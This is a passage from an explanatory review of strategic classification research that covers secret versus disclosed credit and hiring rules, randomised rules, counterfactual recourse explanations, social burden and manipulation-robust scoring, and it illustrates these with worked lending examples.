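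These results are for the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the applicants, and how they decide between equally promising options, to cause as many mistakes as possible. The proofs also assume that the lender doesn't randomise and that it eventually learns whether each applicant was good, even if it refused her. Real lenders rarely find out whether the applicants they refused were good. The multiplication is limited when the lender is choosing among only a few possible rules, because a cautious method then keeps the total number of mistakes roughly in proportion to the number of rules, however long applicants' memories are.

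The memory result is probably the more relevant one for credit. Applicants plausibly rely on outdated advice, and a lender that has just improved its rule has good reason to tell them about the change. The result matters less for a lender that rarely changes its rule, since old information stays correct.

### When the employer gains and applicants lose

Wang and colleagues assume that, while the rule is secret, applicants cannot guess that the employer uses a feature that is only correlated with talent. This assumption favours secrecy. Even so, disclosure in their model can help the employer because it pushes talented people to invest in the feature that makes them productive, though it can also leave applicants worse off.

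Suppose a software company secretly favours people who contribute to open-source projects, because talented programmers tend to do this anyway. A talented programmer gets the job without doing anything extra. Once the company publishes its rule, everybody contributes, and she has to take an expensive course to stand out. The company gains a better-trained programmer, but if the job pays the same as before, she has lost the price of the course. Less talented applicants who contributed and were still turned down have lost the time they spent on it.

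Some applicants gain from disclosure. For example, a talented programmer who never worked on open-source projects had no chance under the secret rule, but can now qualify by taking the course. Whether applicants gain as a group depends on how many people are like her and how much everyone else has to spend. If better training also led to higher pay, disclosure could benefit both applicants and employers.

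This result undermines the usual assumption that companies want secrecy and applicants want openness. It also means that a company's decision to publish its rule doesn't prove that publication is good for applicants. The result matters most when applicants have no idea what counts. If they had already guessed that open-source work matters, publishing the rule would change much less.

### Who learns a secret rule

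Some applicants can guess a secret rule much better than others. Prosper's data show which members are connected, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what each person would learn from contacts up to two links away. One well-connected member knew people who had been approved and people who had been refused, and correctly concluded that she would be approved as she was. Another would also have been approved with her real data, but she misjudged the rule because all except one of her contacts had been refused. She changed her features and was turned down. A third gave up because she wrongly thought she could not be approved.

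Researchers call such differences in what groups know about a rule "information discrepancy". Ghalme and colleagues describe a model by Bechavod and colleagues in which each group forms its own version of the rule from what its members know, and the decision-maker wants people to improve rather than game the rule. A group can learn a feature's weight from its own members only if they differ on that feature. In a neighbourhood where nobody has a mortgage, for example, people can't work out how much a mortgage affects a score by comparing their own. Two groups that face the same secret rule may therefore work on different features, and one may work on a feature that hardly affects the score.

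People can also buy this knowledge or get it from insiders, as some customers of the MCAT coaching company and members of the Boston parents' group did. Gaming distorts a ranking most when some applicants can do it more than others, so a decision-maker that can't keep its rule secret from well-connected applicants may do better to tell the other applicants too.

The argument is weaker in hiring, where the ability to figure out what an employer wants may predict good work. None of the models of secret rules discussed here includes this possibility.

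### Naming several possible rules

A decision-maker can also reveal the scoring rule only in part. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Lee Cohen and others, 2024) proposes releasing a set of possible rules that includes the real one, according to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025, revised in 2026). Applicants have beliefs about how likely each rule is and choose the response that seems best on average.

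The lender in the earlier example could announce that its cutoff is either 60 or 65 when it is really 60. An applicant who thinks both equally likely expects an even chance of approval if she buys enough points to reach 60, and certain approval if she reaches 65. Each point costs her 2.5 units, and approval is worth 20. If she starts below 60, the five points from 60 to 65 would cost 12.5 units and add only 10 units of expected benefit, so she aims for 60 at most. Reaching 60 is worthwhile only if she starts above 56. If the lender had published the real cutoff, anyone starting above 52 would have bought the points needed to reach it.

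Hikri and Rosenfeld's *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), which Geary and Gouk also describe, assumes more cautious applicants, who change their features only if every rule in the set would then accept them. In the example, they always aim for 65. The table shows how much these beliefs affect the results, and adds a lender that uses and discloses a cutoff of 68. Good borrowers are again those who start with 60 or more.

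| What the lender announces | Bad borrowers it accepts, as a share of applicants | Good borrowers who pay for points, as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| "The cutoff is 60" | 29% | 0% |
| "60 or 65", and applicants think both equally likely | 16% | 15% |
| "60 or 65", and applicants prepare for the worst | 12% | 19% |
| "The cutoff is 68" | 0% | 29% |

Partial release roughly halves the number of bad borrowers who get in, but partly by making good borrowers pay for points they don't need. The high published cutoff keeps out all the bad borrowers but costs good borrowers even more. A lender that wants to limit both kinds of harm might reasonably choose partial release.

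The lender would struggle to keep applicants uncertain, though. If one approved applicant mentions online that she had 61 points, others can tell that the cutoff isn't 65. The lender's announcement is also true but misleading, because the lender knows the cutoff and chose the second number to make applicants doubt it. A refused applicant who asked how the lender decided could fairly object to being told about a cutoff the lender had never used.

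### Drawing the rule by lot

Geary and Gouk propose that the decision-maker publish several scoring rules and the probability of each, then draw one at random for each decision without publishing the result. Applicants can't find out in advance which rule they will face, however many past results they compare.

Suppose a lender has two rules that are about equally accurate, one based on savings and one on length of employment. An applicant who fails both could fake either feature for 12 units, and approval is worth 20. If the lender always used the savings rule, she would fake her savings and come out 8 units ahead. If the lender instead tosses a coin to choose the rule, faking one feature gives her an even chance of approval, which is worth only 10 units. Faking both guarantees approval but costs 24 units, so she fakes neither. An applicant who already passes one rule has no reason to fake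 the other feature either, since doing so would cost 12 units and gain her only 10.

If faking one feature cost only 8 units and she couldn't fake both, she would fake one and be accepted half the time instead of always. The lottery also hurts good borrowers, because one who passes only one of the rules and can't afford to change the other feature gets turned down half the time.

The best lottery is at least as accurate as the best single rule, because the lender could give that rule a probability of 100 percent. To test whether it can be more accurate in practice, Geary and Gouk compared the best single decision tree they found with an even mixture of two, using three public data sets on houses, consumer credit and card fraud. They computed how applicants would respond instead of observing real people. The mixture was more accurate by up to 15 percentage points on the house data, 13 on card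 fraud and 8 on consumer credit.

These are the largest gains, measured at the level of gaming difficulty that suited the mixture best. When gaming was very hard or very easy, the mixture had no advantage, and at one difficulty level on the consumer credit data it did worse than the single tree. Using more than two trees helped little further. The method also needs two accurate rules that applicants would have to game in different ways. A lender whose accurate rules all depend on the same few features would gain little.

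Geary and Gouk then tested secrecy by letting the simulated applicants share reports of their results, 5 percent of which were false. When applicants had few reports, a secret single tree did at least as well as the published mixture, and considerably better on the house and consumer credit data. But on the card fraud data, this advantage disappeared within 100 shared results. On all three data sets, the mixture ended up more accurate than a single tree that applicants had fully worked out. So secrecy may work better for a test that an employer uses once on a small group of strangers, but poorly for a credit score that millions of people can discuss online.

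Both the random pay weights and the random rules depend on people knowing and believing the odds. Ederer and colleagues' result also requires people to dislike risk, whereas Geary and Gouk assume that applicants care only about their average gain. They add that people who dislike risk would be even more reluctant to game a lottery. Applicants also have to trust that the draw is honest, which may require an outside check. Two people with identical records may get different answers, and this is hard to avoid because the uncertainty discourages gaming.

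Applicants could also try again. If the lender draws a new rule for each application, an applicant who fakes one of the two features has an 88 percent chance of being approved at least once in three attempts. The lender could prevent this by drawing a rule once for each person and keeping it. But if it then had to explain a refusal, it would reveal that applicant's rule, and she could game it.

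## Explanations that say what to change without disclosing the rule

A lender that keeps its rule secret usually still has to explain its refusals. It can give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the applicant what change would have led to approval without revealing the formula. But applicants can often make that change without becoming better borrowers, and some who do what the lender advised get turned down again.

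### The smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and says it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Without understanding the model, the applicant can check whether the lender had the right income, contest the decision if it didn't, and judge whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again. Wachter and colleagues also expected counterfactuals to be less likely than full disclosure to reveal trade secrets or allow gaming, provided there is a reasonable limit on how many a company has to give.

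Let x be the applicant's data and f the scoring rule. The counterfactual is the set of data x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being an acceptance,

where d measures the distance between the two sets of data. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), most work in the field still uses this definition. To find x′, Wachter and colleagues have a computer minimise

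λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the computer raises λ, the weight on the penalty, until x′ comes close enough.

For d, they divide the absolute change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies from person to person, and add up the results. A €1,000 change in income therefore counts for less if incomes differ widely. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features, which are easier to understand.

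Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and score on the law school entrance test (LSAT). They looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would have produced an average predicted grade. With a crude measure of the size of a change, the result for one student was a college grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. With a better measure, the result for the same student was an LSAT score of 34.9. For two black students, the result was a higher LSAT score and being white. Students can't change their race, but this result is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that the predictions don't depend on race, because it shows only one of many ways to change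 the prediction.

### A change in the data may not match any action

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that applicants can't change their data one feature at a time. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each €1,000 of yearly income and 4 points for each year in the current job. An applicant with three years in her job is 10 points short, and the lender tells her that €5,000 more income would have been enough. She finds a new job that pays €5,000 more. This earns her 10 points but loses her 12, because her time in the job goes back to zero, so she is now 12 points short. If she had stayed another year and got a €3,000 raise, she would have gained 4 + 6 = 10 points and got the loan. She couldn't have known this, because the explanation mentioned only income.

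Barocas and colleagues describe gaming, such as opening the second credit card instead of repaying debt, as a special case of the same problem.

They also criticise how distance is measured, which is by dividing each change by the median absolute deviation for that factor. The applicant to the first made-up lender was 50 points short and could have passed with 50 percentage points less utilisation or ten more years of credit history. If the median absolute deviation is 20 percentage points for utilisation and five years for history, the distances are 50/20 = 2.5 and 10/5 = 2. The computer picks the smaller distance, so the lender in effect advises her to wait ten years. If other people's utilisation varied more, with a deviation of 30 points, its distance would be 1.7 and the computer would pick utilisation instead. The advice thus depends on how much other people differ from one another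 rather than on how hard either change is for her.

It would make more sense to measure distance by how hard a change would be for the applicant. But this differs from person to person, and to find out, a lender would have to pry into her health, family and career plans. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving each applicant several different counterfactuals so that she can choose. This is sensible, but Barocas and colleagues point out that every additional counterfactual reveals more of the rule. Online simulators that let people try out changes also reveal more of it with each use.

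The rule may also change before the applicant has done what the lender advised. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period. This would protect the applicant, but it could be expensive for the lender if she reached the target by gaming the rule.

### Advice that suits the lender

Usually many different changes would have led to approval, so the lender has a lot of choice about which to mention. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that offers loans at several interest rates. It could explain how to qualify for an expensive loan, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also think it is worth exploring a duty to act in the applicant's interest,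 like the one lawyers owe their clients.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, work out which explanations a lender should give to earn the most. Suppose an applicant has a 50 percent chance of repaying, the lender breaks even at 60 percent, and approval is worth 20 units to her. Cutting her debt by a fifth would cost her 6 units and raise her chance of repaying to 65 percent. Cutting it by half would cost 16 units and raise the chance to 80 percent. Under the usual method, the lender would tell her about the smaller cut. Under Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's method, the lender would mention only the larger one, because she would still find it worthwhile and the lender would earn more. She would gain 4 units, rather than the 14 she would have gained from the smaller cut.

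They argue that the larger change is likely to be better for her in the long run. That may well be true of debt, but she might have preferred to decide for herself. Their method is harder to defend when the lender chooses its decisions and explanations together. The lender then refuses some people it could profitably accept, because refusing them gets them to improve further. It would refuse a loan to an applicant with a 65 percent chance of repaying, who deserved it on the lender's own terms, just so that she would raise her chance to 80 percent.

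The lender also limits how many different explanations it gives out, to protect its rule. Finding the best set of a given size is computationally hard, but a simple method, repeatedly adding the explanation that raises profit most, achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible profit. In simulations with data on loans and credit cards, the lender did better with explanations chosen this way than with those that required the least effort from applicants, or with none. In the credit card data, though, the best set contained nothing that customers over 60 could use until the researchers required explanations for every age group.

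These results rest on the assumption that an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on her data, regardless of how she changed them. Lowering her credit utilisation by opening a second card is then treated as just as much of an improvement as lowering it by paying off debt. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this assumption is likely to fail in practice. If it does, the advice that looks most profitable could be the advice that most improves applicants' data without making them more likely to repay.

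In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021) have the lender recommend an action without saying what the action will achieve. Before training its rule, the lender announces how it will choose its recommendations. Each applicant then decides whether to follow the one she receives. Suppose approval is again worth 20 units to an applicant, paying off some debt costs her 10, and there's a 30 percent chance that paying would turn a refusal into an approval. Otherwise, the decision would be the same whether or not she paid. If the lender tells her nothing, she expects a benefit of only 6 units from paying, which is less than the cost, so she doesn't pay.

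Now the lender recommends paying off debt whenever it would make the difference, and also in 43 percent of the cases where it wouldn't. Applicants who get the recommendation know that paying has an even chance of mattering, so it is worth 10 units on average, exactly what it costs. If they follow the recommendation, 60 percent of applicants pay off debt, compared with 30 percent under full disclosure and none under secrecy.

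Harris and colleagues show that neither side is worse off on average than without recommendations. But in this example the applicant would prefer full disclosure, because she would then take on the burden of changing only when it affected the decision. She would gain 3 units on average, compared with none under the recommendations. The lender does better with recommendations because half of the people who follow its advice take on that burden without affecting the decision. Such advice is also far from the counterfactual that the EU's Court of Justice suggested.

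In simulations using the records of 9,282 customers with home equity credit lines, the recommendations served the lender at least as well as either alternative, and helped it more when applicants were less sure of the rule. The lender in the model knows what applicants believe and how hard each action is for them, which real lenders can only guess.

### Why feature weights can mislead

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, find that the usual explanations based on feature weights can lead an applicant to do something that leaves her worse off. Such explanations often describe a simplified model, such as a straight line that follows the real rule closely near the applicant's own data. She then uses that line to plan her changes, but the real rule may curve away from it.

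In their example, an insurer sets a customer's premium at x², where x measures some aspect of her risk. Her x is 5, so she pays 25. To explain the premium, the insurer gives her the straight line that touches the curve at that point, 10x − 25. Lowering x costs her 9 per unit for the first three units and more per unit after that. Based on the line, she expects that going from 5 to 2 will lower her premium by 30 at a cost of 27, so she does it. Her premium actually falls from 25 to 4, a saving of only 21, so relying on the explanation leaves her 6 worse off.

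Vo and colleagues prove a condition that a simplified model must meet if it is never to cause this kind of loss. Write g for the real rule, f for the simplified one, x₀ for the customer's present data and x for any data that would really lower her premium. Then

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

has to hold for every such x. In other words, the simplified model must never overstate what she would save. If it does so anywhere, there is some customer whose costs would make the wrong change look attractive. The condition alone isn't a guarantee, because the simplified model could still show a saving for a change that brings none at all.

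Popular explanation tools don't ensure that the condition holds. LIME, for instance, fits a straight-line model around one person's data. SHAP divides the score among the features by comparing the person with other people, so the sign of a feature's value doesn't tell her whether to raise or lower that feature. Vo and colleagues construct a case in which raising a feature lowers the customer's premium. SHAP gives that feature a value of −3 if other customers' values run from 2 to 5, and +12 if they run from 2 to 8, even though the premium rule and the customer are the same in both cases.

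Recommending an action and stating its result avoids the problem. The insurer could tell the customer that her premium would fall to 4 if she reduced x to 2. She knows that she pays 25 now and that the change would cost her 27, so she can see that it isn't worth making. Counterfactual explanations are one type of recommended action, but the recommendation doesn't have to be the smallest change.

Companies lose little by limiting their explanations to recommended actions. Vo and colleagues prove that any behaviour a company could bring about with another harmless explanation, it could also bring about with recommended actions. This holds only if customers with the same data who get the same explanation respond in the same way, and they may not. Three customers with identical records might each choose a different change after seeing a simplified model, because different changes are easiest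 for each of them, whereas a single recommendation only lets them follow it or not. The company could reduce this loss of choice by first asking customers what they prefer, for example whether they would rather take a driving course or have a device in the car that records how they drive.

Vo and colleagues simulated 100 customers facing a strongly curved rule. A curved approximation of the rule led 49 percent of them to make changes that left them worse off, and LIME led 95 percent to do so. Recommended actions misled nobody, even though the researchers generated them at random, because the simulation assumes that customers turn down any bad offer. The other two figures would be lower for a rule closer to a straight line. A straight line can be exact for a simple sum of points, like the new SCHUFA score over much of its range.

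The researchers also trained a scoring rule and its recommendations together on German credit data. The rule's F1 score was 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when the recommendations came from a fixed method for finding counterfactuals. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and falls when the rule accepts bad borrowers or rejects good ones. About 84 percent of the simulated applicants followed the recommendations.

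All of this assumes that applicants either follow the recommendation or do nothing. Vo and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that applicants often can't experiment freely, since a loan application can involve fees and a credit check, and insurers may limit how many quotes a person can get. They also wanted to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of whatever else people know. But an applicant who learns that 30 percent utilisation would have been enough also learns that utilisation matters, and she might try 40 percent first or tell a friend.

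More importantly, the guarantee protects applicants but not the validity of the score. In the model, an applicant follows a recommendation if her data reach certain values, whether she repays debt or opens a second credit card. If gaming is easy, she has more reason to follow the advice.

### Advice that makes people better qualified

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) argue that decision-makers should recommend only actions that improve the applicant's qualification. Their example is a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid, partly from their symptoms. A coughing visitor could most easily get in by taking cough drops. An ordinary counterfactual search could recommend this because it looks only for changes that would alter the model's decision, but the visitor would still be as infectious as before.

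Their method replaces the condition that the rule must accept the applicant. It looks for the action a that minimises

cost(a), subject to P(qualified after a) ≥ γ,

where γ is how sure the decision-maker wants to be, say 90 percent. Cough drops fail this test at any price, but vaccination could pass. The decision-maker then has to make sure that its rule recognises the improvement, so that the applicant also gets accepted.

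A lender can much more safely promise approval to people who follow its advice if the advice makes them better borrowers. When the advice is open to gaming, such a promise is what König and colleagues call "a binding commitment to misclassification", because the lender has to approve people it expects to default. Without the promise, applicants may put in a lot of effort and then find that the rule has changed. If the advice has made them better borrowers, any accurate new rule should accept them too.

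Such explanations require knowing which changes cause improvement. König and colleagues' method needs either a full model of how the features and the outcome affect one another, or a map of which ones affect which, with no hidden common causes. With only the map, it can estimate how well an action works on average for similar people, but not for a particular applicant. They show that the method works on synthetic and partly synthetic data, where they know the causes. A lender usually doesn't know them, because its records rarely show which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it.

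Advice on how to improve also can't replace the reasons for the refusal. If the hospital model had turned a visitor away for a cough caused by asthma, advice to get vaccinated would not help her contest the decision. König and colleagues accept this, and add that gaming isn't always wrong, for instance when the model serves a morally questionable purpose.

Some researchers combine such advice with other measures. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes choosing the scoring rule and the advice together, taking into account which changes affect the true outcome, and reports much weaker incentives for gaming and better predictions. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models a population in which some institutions give refused applicants counterfactual explanations and also try to catch cheating. In this model, unqualified people can all end up improving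 instead of faking. But when nearly all institutions do neither, unqualified people go back to faking, because it still gets them accepted and is easier than improving.

### When many people take the same advice

Advice that works for one applicant can stop working once thousands have followed it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that interviews software engineers if they have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could do the degree, which would teach her a lot, or install a tool that automatically generates GitHub activity every day without teaching her anything.

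Suppose the company interviews any applicant who has at least a 60 percent chance of being qualified, judging by past applicants with similar data. Of 100 very active GitHub users, 80 are qualified, so it invites all 100. It then advises 100 rejected applicants, 20 of them qualified, to become more active, and they all install the tool. Now only 100 of the 200 very active applicants, or 50 percent, are qualified, so once the company retrains its model on the new data, it rejects the whole group. The 100 people who took the advice are rejected again, and the 80 qualified programmers who never used the tool lose their interviews.

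König and colleagues call advice "performatively valid" if following it gets a person accepted by the retrained model whenever it would have gotten her accepted by the old one, however much of the new data comes from people who followed advice. They show that advice can fail this test if it tells people to change something that is only a sign of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. It can also fail if the choice of advice depends on such signs, because the advice a person received may then indicate how qualified she is. In their experiments, ordinary counterfactual explanations often became invalid, while improvement-focused advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings. They therefore warn against using ordinary counterfactuals as advice.

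Even when applicants genuinely improve, a scoring rule can become less accurate. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023), by Hidde Fokkema and colleagues, compares a rule's error rate before and after rejected applicants act on advice. According to König and colleagues' summary, even the best possible rule typically becomes less accurate.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. Refusing an applicant with a 20 percent chance is a mistake 20 percent of the time. The smallest change that gets her accepted raises her predicted chance to exactly 50 percent. If her actual chance rises to match, accepting her is a mistake half of the time. If she only games the rule, her actual chance is still 20 percent, and accepting her is a mistake 80 percent of the time.

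A higher error rate is not necessarily bad. When applicants truly improve, more people repay their debts than before, and the lender roughly breaks even on the new loans. The error rate rises because the lender advises people to make the smallest change that would get them approved, which puts them near the cutoff, where predictions are least certain. If the lender instead recommended a change that truly raised an applicant's chance of repaying to 90 percent, it would be wrong only 10 percent of the time. This favours the larger changes that Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez recommend, as long as applicants can manage them.

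When places are limited, advice can fail even if everyone who receives it improves and the scoring rule stays the same. Suppose a university has 100 places and this year's cutoff is 620. It tells 50 rejected applicants how to reach 620, and all of them do. If next year's other applicants are as good as this year's, 150 people will score 620 or more, the cutoff will rise, and applicants who followed the advice and scored exactly 620 will be among the first rejected.

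*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker choose whom to advise and set target scores that allow for the higher cutoff. In experiments with synthetic and real data, giving each person her own target could make the advice more reliable, but it required more effort from applicants. A common target generally gave a better balance of reliability and effort when the decision-maker accepted low or medium reliability.

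### What applicants can learn by comparing explanations

Limiting how many explanations each person gets doesn't stop applicants from pooling them. Suppose three people refused by the first made-up lender compare their explanations. They don't know their scores, but they suspect that the rule is a sum of points.

| Applicant | Missed payments | Credit history | Highest utilisation the lender would have accepted |
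|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | None | 2 years | 30 percent |
| Ben | None | 4 years | 40 percent |
| Cleo | Some | 10 years | 30 percent |

Ana and Ben can see that two more years of history make up for ten more percentage points of utilisation. Ana and Cleo can see that a clean record is worth eight years of history. From this they can work out which combinations of the three features the lender would accept, although it never told them the weights or the cutoff.

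Copying a complicated model would take far more than three explanations. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) describes how an outsider can collect a model's decisions and explanations and train a copy on them. A counterfactual helps more than a bare refusal because it adds an example that the model would accept, usually one close to the cutoff. Whoever has the copy can search it for the easiest way to get accepted, and other applicants can't, so the gaming is likely to be uneven.

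Harris and colleagues assume that each applicant keeps her recommendation to herself, and say that people who see several recommendations might be able to reconstruct the rule. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested a milder leak, in which some applicants also learn one other explanation at random and follow whichever suits them better. Their method kept most of its advantage for the lender over the other methods even when such leaks were common.

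Their limit on the total number of different explanations offers some protection against pooling. In the loan data, they used only 20 explanations for 400 possible combinations of features. Applicants who shared their explanations would keep finding the same 20 examples and learn little about exactly where the cutoff lies. But with so few explanations, many applicants would get a target well beyond what they needed to be accepted.

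## Scoring rules that stay valid when published

Applicants who compare explanations can piece a rule together, so a decision-maker may do better to design the rule as if applicants already knew it. Under deferred acceptance, a method of assigning school places, families gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, even if they know the rule. A lender can't remove the benefit of gaming in this way, because good and bad borrowers both want to be approved, but it can still look for a rule that works tolerably well when people game it.

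### Raising the cutoff

The lender with the cutoff of 60 could publish a cutoff of 68 instead, which keeps out the bad borrowers but makes some good ones pay for points. A borrower who starts with 64 used to get her loan without doing anything. Now she has to buy 10 points of b for 10 units, half of what the loan is worth to her. Buying the points makes her no better at repaying, and the lender doesn't get the 10 units either.

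Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this kind of waste. They define a rule's social burden as

E[cost of the cheapest change that gets an applicant accepted | she would repay],

which is an average over good borrowers only. If, as before, only applicants who start with 60 or more will repay, the cutoff of 60 has no social burden, and the cutoff of 68 has one of about 6 units.

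Milli and colleagues prove that when applicants can game their scores but cannot become more creditworthy, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary cutoff after gaming also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that looking more creditworthy always costs something and looking less creditworthy costs nothing. As the cutoff rises, accuracy improves and then declines, while the burden never falls. They therefore recommend that decision-makers usually choose a cutoff between the ordinary one and the most accurate one.

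They also suggest raising the cutoff gradually, because applicants need time to learn how to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, swapped tips about Amazon's recommendation algorithms in private chat groups. A gradual increase would also spare some good borrowers from rejection while they don't yet know that they need extra points.

### When gaming costs some people more

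A high cutoff does more harm if some people pay more for the same change. Suppose raising b by one point costs members of a poorer group 2 units instead of 1. They can then afford to add only 4 points to their score instead of 8, so those who start between 60 and 64 can't reach 68, and the lender refuses good borrowers it used to accept.

The table compares three cutoffs for two groups with the same starting scores. In each cell, the better-off group's figure comes first. The percentages are shares of all applicants in the group.

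| Cutoff | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers refused | Social burden in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 29% and 16% | 0% and 0% | 0 and 0 |
| 64 | 16% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 1.6 and 3.1 |
| 68 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 16% | 6.1 and 12.1 |

No single cutoff is right for both groups. At 64, the lender makes no mistakes about the poorer group but accepts many bad borrowers from the better-off one. At 68, it makes no mistakes about the better-off group but refuses almost a third of the poorer group's good borrowers. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), by Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, models this situation. As Milli and colleagues summarise the model, the decision-maker's best rule wrongly refuses only members of the disadvantaged group and wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged one.

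Hu and colleagues prove that subsidising the poorer group's costs, an obvious remedy, can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off. In the lender example, suppose most applicants are poor, so the lender chooses the cutoff of 64. It then starts to pay half the poorer group's cost of b. Now everyone can afford 8 extra points, and the lender raises the cutoff to 68. A poor borrower who starts with 62 used to pay 10 units to reach 64. With the subsidy, she pays 15 to reach 68. One who starts with 64 used to pay nothing and now pays 10. Better-off borrowers also have to reach 68, without a subsidy. The theorem shows only that subsidies can have this effect. A lender that promised to keep its cutoff at 64 would avoid the problem but accept more bad borrowers.

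Groups can also differ in their starting scores. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Even if raising a score by one point were equally hard for everyone, a higher cutoff would therefore burden black borrowers more, and the gap in burden grows as the cutoff rises. The researchers used real scores but had to assume how hard it is to raise one, so their results don't establish how large the gap is in practice.

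A lender could miss such a gap if it checked only whether it accepts the same share of good borrowers from each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that equal shares don't guarantee similar burdens. For example, the lender might accept 80 percent of good borrowers in both groups, while the rejected 20 percent miss the cutoff by 2 points in one group and 10 in the other.

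### Putting less weight on features that are easy to change

The lender could rely less on b instead of raising the cutoff. How much less depends on how people respond to b's weight. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper on the Kenyan experiment, models this response by assuming that the cost of a change grows with the square of its size. The incentive to change a feature then grows in proportion to its weight.

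Take a lender that wants the size of each loan to match the applicant's quality q, and bases the loan on β times a single feature x. Without gaming, x equals q exactly. Once the lender publishes β, an applicant raises x by gβ, where g is how easily she can change it. Suppose that q and g are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The lender can subtract the average effect of gaming from everyone's loan, so only the differences between people matter, and its mean squared error is

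(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The (1 − β)² term comes from the lender giving a good predictor too little weight. The β⁴ term comes from uneven gaming, and it grows quickly with the weight because people respond more to a higher weight and the lender then multiplies their response by that weight.

| How the lender chooses β | β | Error on ungamed data | Error after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit it to ungamed data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
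| Refit it to new data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Allow for how applicants will respond | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The rule with β = 1 is perfect until the lender publishes it. Its error then rises to 1, the same as if the lender gave everybody the same loan. The rule that works best once published does worse than β = 1 on ungamed data, because it uses less of the feature's information to discourage gaming. A lender that compared the three rules on old records would therefore pick the one that does worst after publication.

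Refitting gets most of the way to the best rule, but it takes the amount of gaming as fixed, when a lower weight would reduce it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik show that decisions should generally depend less on manipulable data than refitting would suggest. The lender then has to resist refitting, because with β at 0.59 the latest data would seem to justify a weight of 0.74. If it kept refitting, gaming would increase and the weight would end up at 0.68.

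A separate scoring company may find it easier to keep the weight on easily changed features low. Frankel and Kartik describe a related paper by Ian Ball, *Scoring Strategic Agents*, in which an intermediary combines several features into one score and a decision-maker uses the score however it likes. The intermediary can commit to its weights even though it can't control the decisions. A bank using a credit score, for example, could rely more heavily on the whole score, but it couldn't restore the weight of one easily changed feature unless it also had the underlying data.

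As before, the harm comes from differences in how easily people can game the score. If g were the same for everyone, the lender could keep β at 1 without losing accuracy. If people who game easily also tend to be better borrowers, the best weight may go up.

Refitting can also leave large errors. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three features, one of them highly predictive but easy to change. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on ungamed data and about 4,200 once people gamed it. Refitting made the weights swing back and forth, and after a thousand rounds the error was still above 1,000. A rule that accounted for gaming had an error of about 7. They chose the numbers to show how much damage gaming can do, so the simulation doesn't predict how large the errors would be in practice.

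### An experiment with phones in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested such a rule on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They wanted to imitate digital credit apps, which some borrowers already game. They cite a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for seeming to have certain characteristics.

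Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls they made, but not what they said. In some weeks they received a flat payment, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. The researchers used a survey and a reasoning test to measure the characteristics that the rules would later try to predict, such as income and intelligence.

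To estimate manipulation costs, the researchers offered people payments such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call in a week. They chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and a few offers instead deducted money for each call or text. Paying one cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, although this estimate is imprecise. Paying one cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called in those hours by only 0.5.

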